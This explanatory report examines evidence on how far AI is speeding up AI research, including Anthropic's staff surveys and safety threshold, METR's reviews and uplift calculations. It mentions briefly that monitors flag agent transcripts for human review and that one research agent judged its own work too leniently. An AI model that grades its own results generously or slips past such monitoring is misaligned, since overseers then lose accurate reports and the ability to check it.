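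For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, researchers led by Sayash Kapoor at Princeton gave an AI system the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked each paper's authors to grade what it produced. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a certain kind of neural network. The system ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each question, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a reprint of an article from *Nature*'s publisher.

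The authors gave the system 2 out of 6 for one paper and 1 out of 6 for the other. It did the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments in a few days without getting stuck on errors, and it didn't cheat. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, failed to go back when a method didn't work, and reviewed its own work too leniently. It kept narrowing its conclusions until they covered very little, and it finished with a lot of unused time and computing credit. Some other researchers think a system with stricter built-in checks would avoid some of these problems. Two papers is also a very small sample, and the graders knew which approach they had taken themselves.

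Epoch also tested AI on 11 tasks from its own office work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average score of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In an earlier test, a researcher at Epoch tried to automate some of his own tasks, and AI failed all of them.

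A score of 65% means that the models met 65% of the requirements, not that AI can do 65% of the work. An article that meets two thirds of the requirements may take a person nearly as long to fix as to write. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch's verdict on whether AI could automate its work was "not yet".

METR examined AI research more directly in its autumn evaluations. Before Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) spent ten business days testing whether the model would dramatically accelerate the company's R&D. The five tasks included a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on a limited budget. METR wrote the summary, but Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text.

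In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded from tests of public models that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). One difficulty is that fewer of the test tasks are still hard for the models. METR had already found that Claude Mythos Preview could do tasks of at least 16 hours, which Anthropic notes was near the upper limit of what METR could measure without new tasks.

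### Why these results seem to disagree

Most of the apparent disagreement comes from how much of the project people had done before the AI started, and what they compared it with:

| Test | What the AI received | Comparison | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | A problem, a visible score and a coding agent | Best expert attempt with the same compute | 2.3 times as efficient with compute |
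| InnovationEval | A goal, a method to beat and 3,000 GPU-hours | A successful published technique | 15% of its gain |
| Shadow evaluations | A research question | Judgment of the question's original authors | 2 out of 6 |
| Epoch's work tasks | Assignments from real jobs | The standard for Epoch's staff | 65% of requirements |

The visible score seems especially important because a model that can see it may make progress by trying many variations and keeping the best. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post on the Princeton study, points out that recent progress has been on tasks where success is easy to verify.

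Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by hiding the score from the models on four of their tasks. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the models, because the experts could see their scores. Still, the results suggest that an AI with a clear advantage on TasteVal could lose much of it in ordinary research, where people often have to work out how to tell whether an idea is working.

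Timing explains some of the difference too, but probably not all of it. The Princeton system ran on Opus 4.8, which scored 0.84 on TasteVal, and Opus 5.5 might have done better. But the newer models in InnovationEval also failed, even with the help of what they remembered.

All four results could well be right. An AI might be better than an expert at improving a training script over a weekend and much worse at deciding, over several months, what the field should try next.

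### Which number belongs in which model

Trials of assisted people can help estimate u, after the adjustments for other work and changing tasks, but they can't be used to estimate q. To estimate q, a modeler would need results from AI working alone on a representative sample of research tasks, with records of what the computation cost and how long people spent checking the work. InnovationEval and the Princeton study come closest to this, but together they cover only three research questions.

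Modelers can use Anthropic's 26% in the model in which AI takes over a share of tasks, if they first convert it into a share of the time people used to spend. They can't use it in the second-workforce formula, because a person was involved in all the measured work. A model that uses both u and q must also avoid counting agents' work twice.

It matters a great deal whether automation is complete. Jaffe and Sherburn show this by putting their result into the model by Cunningham and colleagues, which asks how much research effort rises when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability. Algorithmic progress can sustain itself if the rise is more than about 0.154 on the log scale. Their calculation amounts to the condition

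e × 0.151 + a × g > 0.154

Here e is the share of research spending that goes to experiments directed by AI, and a is the share that goes to AI researchers. The gain in experimental efficiency per point on the index is 0.151, from the trend in TasteVal. The gain per point in the quality of AI researchers' work is g, which Cunningham and colleagues put between 0.15 and 0.3.

If a company has no human researchers and splits its spending evenly between experiments and AI researchers, then with g at 0.2 the left side is 0.176 and progress sustains itself. If human researchers still receive a third of the spending and the rest is split evenly, the left side is only 0.117. Raising g to 0.3 brings it to 0.150, still just below the threshold. This calculation includes no gain from the human third, though better AI would presumably help those people too.

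This result depends on TasteVal's recent trend holding for experiments far larger than those in the test, and nobody has checked whether it does. Existing evidence, including benchmarks, is insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated AI research, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

### What is left for people

The clearest remaining job is deciding what to work on. TasteVal leaves this out, and AI seems to be worse at it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Guessing would give 50%, so Fable 5 got a little over a third of the way from chance to human agreement. The benchmark measures only agreement with people's preferences, so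 it can't show whether the proposals they liked would have led to better research.

People also have to check whether the AI's results are true. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect human work to shift toward verifying that experiments were designed and run correctly. They recommend that companies record how many researchers they employ, how they split spending between people and computing, and how the researchers spend their time. Those records would help a modeler tell whether AI is taking over people's work or giving them more to check.

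At Anthropic's scale, people can't check everything. Its automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and a person reviews only the 50 or so with the highest priority. The reviewers look for dangerous behavior. Checking whether an experiment supports its conclusion is a separate job that often requires someone who understands the research well enough to have done it.

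## Anthropic's staff surveys and the safety threshold they informed

Anthropic has used its employees' estimates of their own productivity to help decide whether its models need stronger safeguards. The company worries that AI could speed up AI research so much that new dangers appear before anyone can prepare for them, and its safety policy sets a threshold for this speedup. In early 2026, the company relied mainly on survey answers from 16 employees to argue that its best model could not yet automate research.

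### What counts as crossing the threshold

Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), there are two ways to meet the threshold for automated research and development. One is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

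- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant AI contributions to research. The rate must also be double the fastest one it has seen without such contributions over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
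- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in a year is 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

The policy explicitly distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity. The February version was less clear, and Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in April that people could read it either way. If doubled productivity had been enough, the median answer in Anthropic's February survey would have put the company at the threshold.

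In July, Anthropic clarified how the threshold applies if easy ideas are running out. If progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, but AI keeps it at the old rate, then AI has doubled the rate of progress relative to a world without it. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because there would be little reason to expect the trend to accelerate.

### From 132 engineers to 16 technical staff

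In a late-2025 study, 132 Anthropic engineers reported a productivity gain of about 50%, a factor of 1.5. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the safety report published with the model) describes a survey in which the median answer was a factor of 2. The respondents to that survey were heavy users of Claude, who probably gain more from it than their colleagues do, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show how much the tools improved.

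The next survey mattered more because Anthropic was running out of other evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated tests, so it could no longer use them to show that the model was safely below the level of a junior researcher. On one set of research tasks, the model scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 limit Anthropic had set for ruling out that level. On another test, it made a piece of code 427 times faster, exceeding the 300-fold gain that was meant to represent 40 hours of expert work.

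Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether there was a more than 50% chance that better tooling and scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and manage long tasks) could make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that none thought so. They said the model couldn't manage a week of ambiguous work on its own and didn't understand the company's priorities well enough to make tradeoffs.

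The same people estimated productivity gains of 30% to 700%, or factors of 1.3 to 8, with a median factor of 2 and a mean of about 2.5. Anthropic had deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles, and it called the estimates more modest than those from its earlier surveys of "superusers". The published summary doesn't specify whether respondents were estimating speed, output or value, three measures that METR's later survey found to be very different.

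Anthropic knew this was weak evidence. It wrote on its policy page that ruling out that a model had reached the threshold then in force, which concerned entry-level research work, required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that its precautions would not depend entirely on those assessments.

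There is still a reasonable case for surveying staff. They use a new model on real research before anyone outside the company can, and they notice problems that tests with a clear score miss, such as a model losing track of a large codebase. A survey is also quick. But these advantages apply more to finding out what the model does badly than to measuring how much faster it makes people.

### METR's objections to the survey

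METR reviewed the automated R&D section of the February report and published its conclusions in May. It agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but thought the evidence in the report was inadequate to show this. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research.

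The most serious problem with the survey was its answer options. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the lowest option for the replacement question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each saw a 40% chance would therefore have given the same result as sixteen who each saw a 1% chance. A 40% chance of having a replacement for junior researchers within three months would be a strong reason to prepare for one.

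Anthropic also miscounted one of the 16 answers. Five respondents had initially chosen something other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. The correct result was 15 people below 50% and one missing answer.

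METR considered the follow-ups a minor issue. It saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had only seen summaries of the conversations. Even so, contacting only the people whose answers implied more risk can shift the result in only one direction. The survey's wording could have had a similar effect. Anthropic mentioned ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards, in the title and told staff in the opening that their answers would be a main input in deciding whether the model required it. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

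The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had chosen 16 people at random and none had answered yes, as many as 17% of its technical staff could still have believed that the model would soon replace a junior researcher. METR also doubted that people could judge such questions accurately, because developers in its 2025 trial had badly misjudged their own speed.

Anthropic had asked about replacing people, but progress can accelerate without that. A larger and better-worded survey would still have had this problem. METR gives the example of AI that does all the engineering, runs every experiment and analyzes the results while people only choose the direction of the research. Such an AI might greatly speed up progress without being able to replace the whole research staff.

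METR recommended using a neutral description, including more respondents, and either adding an option for chances below 1% or letting respondents enter any percentage. It also suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs, which would provide evidence about the company as a whole.

### Fourfold productivity without doubled progress

In April 2026, before METR published its review, Anthropic released the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic judged that its progress was still well short of double the old rate. A survey of 130 employees in May seems to have found a similar perceived gain, roughly fourfold, according to besthub.dev's *Anthropic Warns*, a secondhand account.

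The two statements in the system card are compatible. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold gain. Faster researchers improve the algorithms but don't supply more chips. If the doubling has to come from research alone, algorithms must improve 27-fold in a year, which is normally three years of algorithmic progress.

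Suppose, as before, that labor has a weight of one half in research and that AI doesn't change the supply of experiment compute. Tripling the rate of algorithmic progress then requires a researcher uplift of 3² = 9. Here is what the various survey answers would imply if they were accurate estimates of researcher uplift:

| Researcher uplift | Rate of algorithmic progress | Overall rate of progress | Combined gain in a year |
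|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (late 2025 study) | 1.22 | 1.11 | 11.5 |
| 2 (February median) | 1.41 | 1.21 | 14 |
| 4 (Mythos Preview) | 2 | 1.5 | 27 |
| 8 (highest answer in February) | 2.83 | 1.91 | 67 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 81 |

Even the most enthusiastic respondent in February was slightly below what the threshold would require of the whole company.

This doesn't prove that Anthropic was right about Mythos Preview. With a labor weight of 0.8, a fourfold uplift would double the overall rate of progress. If staff overestimated their gains by a factor of 1.5, as developers did in METR's 2025 trial, the true uplift would be 2.7 and progress would be only 1.3 times as fast. The same survey answer could therefore mean that the threshold was met or that it was still far off. Surveying more people would not help much, because most of the uncertainty is in converting their answers into a rate of progress.

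Staff answering a survey compare their work today with what they could do today without AI, whereas the policy's threshold also requires progress to be faster than it used to be. In February the median employee reported that AI had doubled their productivity, but Anthropic thought, with low confidence, that its models had been improving at a fairly steady exponential rate for about a year. Both could be true if research was getting harder, or if the time saved went into work that contributed little to the next model.

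Individuals may also overlook gains outside their own work, such as those from experiments that agents run overnight. A researcher who writes code four times as fast may spend the saved time waiting for chips that a colleague is using.

Surveys could help more with identifying the cause of an acceleration. If Anthropic's models start improving twice as fast, a graph of their scores won't show whether the cause is better AI tools or a larger budget. If staff reported almost no benefit from AI, that would be evidence against the tools being the cause. But the policy only requires that automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and once most employees report large gains, another survey adds little.

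### The August report and the factor of 1.97

By August, Anthropic had test results as well as its staff's opinions. Its *Risk Report* (2026) assessed its models as of July 15, including an internal-only model it called Model 2. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes a new test called CoBench, in which models try to diagnose problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Model 2 diagnosed 62.8% of them, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%.

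Anthropic also clarified that the outcome it most wants to avoid is a compounding loop that multiplies effective computing power by between a thousand and ten billion within a year. An 81-fold gain is small by comparison. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic treats the doubling as a possible early warning, not as evidence that the danger has arrived.

In its public report, Anthropic described a large speedup from AI that fell short of a doubling. It was less definite in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup factor just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2.

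METR had access to the private version and calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This seems right, because in the policy's example an acceleration of 1.97 gives a combined gain of 76 times in a year, compared with 81 times at exactly two, and nobody can measure AI progress accurately enough to tell those apart.

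In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it.

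Some of the remaining doubt was about the cause of the acceleration. Anthropic was fairly confident that the speedup during 2025 came from something other than AI, although it thought AI had been a key factor in keeping progress fast since then. An indicator of 1.97 therefore doesn't mean AI made research 1.97 times as fast.

### Meeting the threshold on a forecast

On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share-offering documents that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on its observations of current ones. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, because one assessment concerns a single model and the other concerns the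 direction of the company's research.

The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. Including expectations makes sense because a model's test scores reflect research that its developers finished some time ago, so a company that waits for a clear trend may discover the acceleration too late. In its original filing on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, it added that this had happened in the past.

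Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop developing AI. Its plans include logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior by employees or models. Anthropic also promises to delay development if necessary in some situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic hasn't named such a model, so it is unclear whether that requirement applies yet. But the November 10 amendment removed a sentence saying that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

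Outsiders can't check the forecast behind the decision because Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study, found that recent progress was about twice as fast as before. It lists forecasts for future models among the evidence that METR could not share because of Anthropic's redactions.

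## From faster progress at Anthropic back to the speed of its researchers

Trials and surveys start with individual workers, and a modeler then has to estimate how their gains affect the rate of progress. In the autumn of 2026, METR started instead with the rate of progress at Anthropic, and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. From that, one can work backward to estimate how much faster the researchers became.

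Estimates of how much faster Anthropic's researchers work range from about 2 times to more than 10 times, depending on the assumptions. Working backward from the speed of research magnifies errors. If labor has a weight of one half, making researchers four times as fast only doubles the speed of research, so calculating their speedup from the speed of research squares any multiplicative error.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

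According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They worked the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, interviewed around fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

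The main published evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up comes from AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

That interval covers only statistical error. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same index give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests two explanations for the 1.4 figure. The first is that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would probably make 1.9 an overestimate. The second is that other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's own trend may be the better guide. METR's overall judgment is "around twice", but it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

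Recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks these models also rule out an explanation that public models alone leave open, which is that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and progress before and after it was no faster than usual. A single jump can look like a faster rate of progress. If an index normally rises 10 points a year and one lucky discovery adds 5 more, it rises 1.5 times as much as usual that year, even though the underlying rate hasn't changed.

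It is less clear how much progress a point on the index represents. Most of the benchmarks use tasks with clear right answers, and models have improved fastest on such tasks. If Anthropic has shifted its training toward them, the index could speed up more than the models' general ability does. The calculations below assume that a point represents the same amount of progress in 2026 as in 2024.

### The evidence METR could not publish

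Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on the redacted material.

The data METR saw included measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute for each kind of task, scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future one. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

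METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration is much harder to assess than the figure of 1.9. Outsiders can see the trend in the index and argue about how to fit it, but METR's reasons for the 80% are redacted. METR calls its guess substantially uncertain. It is more confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, and it thinks causes other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025.

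There is no obvious reason to think the redactions hide evidence against acceleration, since Anthropic's stated concern was its competitors. But nobody outside Anthropic can check, so a modeler should probably treat the 80% as the opinion of well-informed people who could easily be wrong by a lot.

The result surprised some of the people who had thought most about the subject. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

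### Cotra's calculation

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and didn't see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a post published the next day, Cotra (2026) argued that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

The argument starts with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better research speeds up only the algorithms. If algorithms supplied a share *s* of past progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, then

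P = s × A + (1 − s), so A = 1 + (P − 1) / s

P is the overall rate of progress and A is the rate of algorithmic progress, each as a multiple of its old rate. To double the overall rate, algorithms must improve 3 times as fast if they accounted for half of past progress, and 2.5 times as fast if they accounted for two thirds.

Cotra gives the same range, 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain. For example, if progress doubles in speed, AI causes 80% of the increase, and algorithms supplied two thirds of past progress, then AI has to make algorithmic progress only 2.2 times as fast.

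To get from algorithmic progress to labor, Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function in which labor and experiment compute matter equally. With experiment compute on its old trend, the labor uplift is the square of A, the speedup in algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times the labor.

Cotra means serial uplift, and doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much. If a company's output rises with headcount to the power of 0.7, as Greenblatt and Lifland assumed for moderate growth, a fivefold serial uplift raises output about as much as having ten times the staff.

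### Greenblatt's weights

Greenblatt had done a similar calculation in April, in the Redwood Research essay on whether Mythos Preview really made Anthropic's employees four times as productive. He gave labor a weight of 0.55 and experiment compute 0.45, and assumed that algorithms supply two thirds of AI progress:

A = L^0.55

P = 2/3 × A + 1/3

A serial labor uplift (L) of 4 makes algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Making overall progress twice as fast requires an uplift of about 5.3.

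Under these weights, an uplift of 3.5 doubles the speed of algorithmic progress, because 3.5^0.55 is about 2. But a third of progress comes from larger training runs, and that part doesn't speed up, so overall progress is only 1.67 times as fast. The 3.5 figure for a doubling therefore applies only to algorithmic progress.

Greenblatt is unsure about the weights and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labor somewhat plausible. This makes a big difference to the labor uplift needed to double overall progress:

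| Weight of labor | Algorithms supplied half of past progress | Algorithms supplied two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 39 | 21 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 9 | 6.3 |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 7.4 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 4.8 | 3.7 |

Cotra and Greenblatt hardly disagree at this stage, since Greenblatt's 5.3 is well inside Cotra's range of 4 to 9. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling the speed of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing, or about 40. Greenblatt was very skeptical of this, and under his weights a 40-fold uplift would make progress more than 5 times as fast. Anthropic's figure is close to the 39 in the table, so it is possible, but only if labor matters much less than compute. Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic's survey mostly captured a general impression, in which case the 40 might not be a labor uplift at all.

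METR's estimate is itself uncertain, and the uncertainty grows on the way back to labor. The next table assumes that AI causes 80% of the acceleration, that algorithms supplied two thirds of past progress, and that experiment compute stayed on its old trend:

| Overall rate of progress | Labor uplift, Greenblatt's weights | Labor uplift, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest of METR's analyses) | 1.2 | 1.3 |
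| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1.5 (low end of interval) | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| 2.8 (high end of interval) | 8.1 | 10 |

The high end of METR's interval is less than twice the low end, but the corresponding labor uplifts differ by a factor of more than 3. These uplifts still overlap with the uplift of about 2.5 that Kwa inferred from Anthropic's code output in the spring. The two estimates needn't match exactly, because the models improved between them.

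All of these calculations assume a Cobb-Douglas production function. If the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute were 0.5 instead, with equal weights, even unlimited labor could only double the speed of research. METR's main estimate, with 80% due to AI, requires algorithmic progress 2.08 times as fast, which would be impossible at that elasticity without more experiment compute. So if compute did stay on its old trend and METR is right, the elasticity is probably higher than 0.5.

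### Ideas that get harder to find

Cotra's final figure, an uplift of perhaps 10, is about twice Greenblatt's 5.3, mainly because it accounts for diminishing returns as ideas run out. Greenblatt calculated the speed of research at a given moment and deliberately left out diminishing returns, while Cotra asked how much uplift Anthropic needs now, after several months of faster progress.

Before AI helped much, companies kept up a steady pace by hiring more people and buying more compute as each discovery got harder than the last. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Hiring doesn't speed up to match, so AI has to supply the additional labor, and more of it every month.

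Cotra doesn't derive the 10 in the main text, but a simple calculation shows what it requires. Suppose research effort must grow by a factor of *r* each year to maintain the old pace. A company whose algorithms improve at 2.5 times the old pace for six months makes 1.25 years of normal progress, which puts it 0.75 years ahead of schedule. To continue at that speed, it needs 2.5 × r^0.75 times the research effort it would otherwise have had. If labor and compute have equal weights and compute stays on its old trend, the labor uplift is the square of this, or 6.25 × r^1.5.

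| Yearly growth in effort needed to hold the old pace | Uplift at the start | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 1.4 times | 6.3 | 10 | 17 |
| 2 times | 6.3 | 18 | 50 |

An uplift of 10 fits if effort has to grow about 1.4-fold a year and AI has been driving the acceleration for about six months. But an AI company's research budget can grow much faster than that. If the budget had to double each year just to hold the old pace, the necessary uplift would be 50 after a year, more than anyone at Anthropic is known to have reported. Either ideas don't get harder that quickly, or something besides labor is contributing to the acceleration.

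Greenblatt's 5.3 and Cotra's 10 therefore suit different purposes. Someone who wants to know what a given uplift does to research today can use Greenblatt's formula without the correction. A model that follows research over several years usually has its own term for ideas getting harder. A modeler who used Cotra's 10 as the initial effect of AI in such a model would have to start it with the ideas already partly used up.

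### Twelve times, according to staff

Anthropic's staff have informally said that internal models now give them an uplift of about 12. Cotra writes that this lines up surprisingly well with 10.

The agreement is weak evidence, because Cotra says that substantially more or less than 10 is plausible, so reports of 6 or 20 could also have seemed to fit. It is also unclear what the staff meant by 12. In METR's spring survey, people who said they worked 3 times as fast estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. If the staff meant how much longer their current tasks would take without AI, their serial uplift could be a small fraction of 12.

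If the staff's figure of 12 were an accurate serial uplift and ideas were not getting harder, overall progress would be 2.9 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula, just above the top of METR's interval. The staff could be exaggerating. Developers in METR's 2025 trial did so by a factor of 1.5, and correcting for the same exaggeration here would reduce the 12 to 8. Or the staff could be right, with much of the uplift going into keeping up with harder problems. We can't tell which from the rate of progress alone.

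### More compute for faster researchers

Cotra and Greenblatt both assume that experiment compute stays on its old trend, but a company that can suddenly write experiments several times as fast has good reason to buy more chips to run them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this extra compute accounts for a large part of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI.

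Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's weights. If AI makes labor U times as productive and another chip always costs the same, the most profitable response is to increase experiment compute by U as well. The speed of research is then

U^0.55 × U^0.45 = U

On a log scale, labor contributes 55% of this increase and compute 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to experiment compute, with the remaining 20% due to other causes.

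If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic's researchers have sped up much less than Cotra thinks. Doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast. If compute rises in step with labor, that takes an uplift of 2.5, compared with 5.3 under the same weights when compute stays on trend. For METR's main estimate, the uplift falls from 3.8 to 2.1. The weights also no longer affect the result, because they add up to one. The range from 3.7 to 39 in the table of weights comes almost entirely from assuming that compute didn't respond.

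The published evidence is consistent with this. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but experiments are a different use of the same chips. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, METR's only other statement on this was that it saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can get more experiment compute. One researcher told METR that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones work, and another was limited by ideas and compute but no longer by code. Testing ten ideas takes about ten times as much compute as testing one, unless the tests get smaller.

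The weakest assumption is that another chip always costs the same. Anthropic has to buy it in a market where everyone wants chips, or take it away from training or customers. According to Barlark, Tadepalli considered several ways in which AI's share could be as high as 80% after all:

- The cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold each time the company doubled the amount. If labor and compute are poor substitutes for each other, even a fourfold rise would leave AI's share below 75%.
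- If prices were steady but Anthropic was slow to shift compute toward experiments, it would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" by this, since AI companies think about the allocation of compute all the time.
- Labor could have a much higher weight, such as 0.9. But companies should spend on each input in proportion to its weight, and Epoch AI estimates that staff cost less than research compute, which suggests a weight below 0.55.

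To illustrate the condition on cost, suppose a company buys compute until the next chip costs as much as the research it adds is worth, and AI gives its researchers a fourfold uplift. At a constant price, the company would use 4 times as much experiment compute. If the cost of additional compute instead rises 2.5-fold each time the amount used doubles, it would use only about 1.5 times as much. AI would then account for about 80% of the combined effect of labor and compute. If a fifth of the total acceleration came from other causes, AI's share of the total would be about 64%.

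A cost increase that steep seems high for a company that can rent chips from several suppliers, but not absurd when chips are scarce and paying customers want them too. A figure between 44% and 64% is therefore easier to defend than 44% or 80%, if the rest of Tadepalli's argument holds.

Tadepalli's explanation for why progress sped up in October 2025 requires experiment compute to have grown faster than it did before then, and spending data don't settle whether it did. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include training and serving customers, so they don't show how fast experiment compute grew. A steady fourfold rise each year would also have been part of the old trend, so it can't by itself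 explain the speedup.

Anthropic could check this with its own records. When it estimated that Claude leads 26% of its research, it also proposed, in the same publication, that AI companies regularly report how they allocate their compute. Figures for the compute used in experiments alone, going back to 2024, would show how far it rose above its old trend. Those figures would narrow the range of possible researcher uplifts more than another survey of researchers would.

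METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% could both be right, because they may answer different questions. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the extra compute, on the grounds that it was only worth buying once AI had made researchers faster. That is the correct way to count when asking how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. But a model with separate inputs for labor and compute already includes the effect of buying more compute, so it will count that effect twice if its labor input is based on the full 80%.

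### No clear speedup at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speedup in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more compute and organizational investment.

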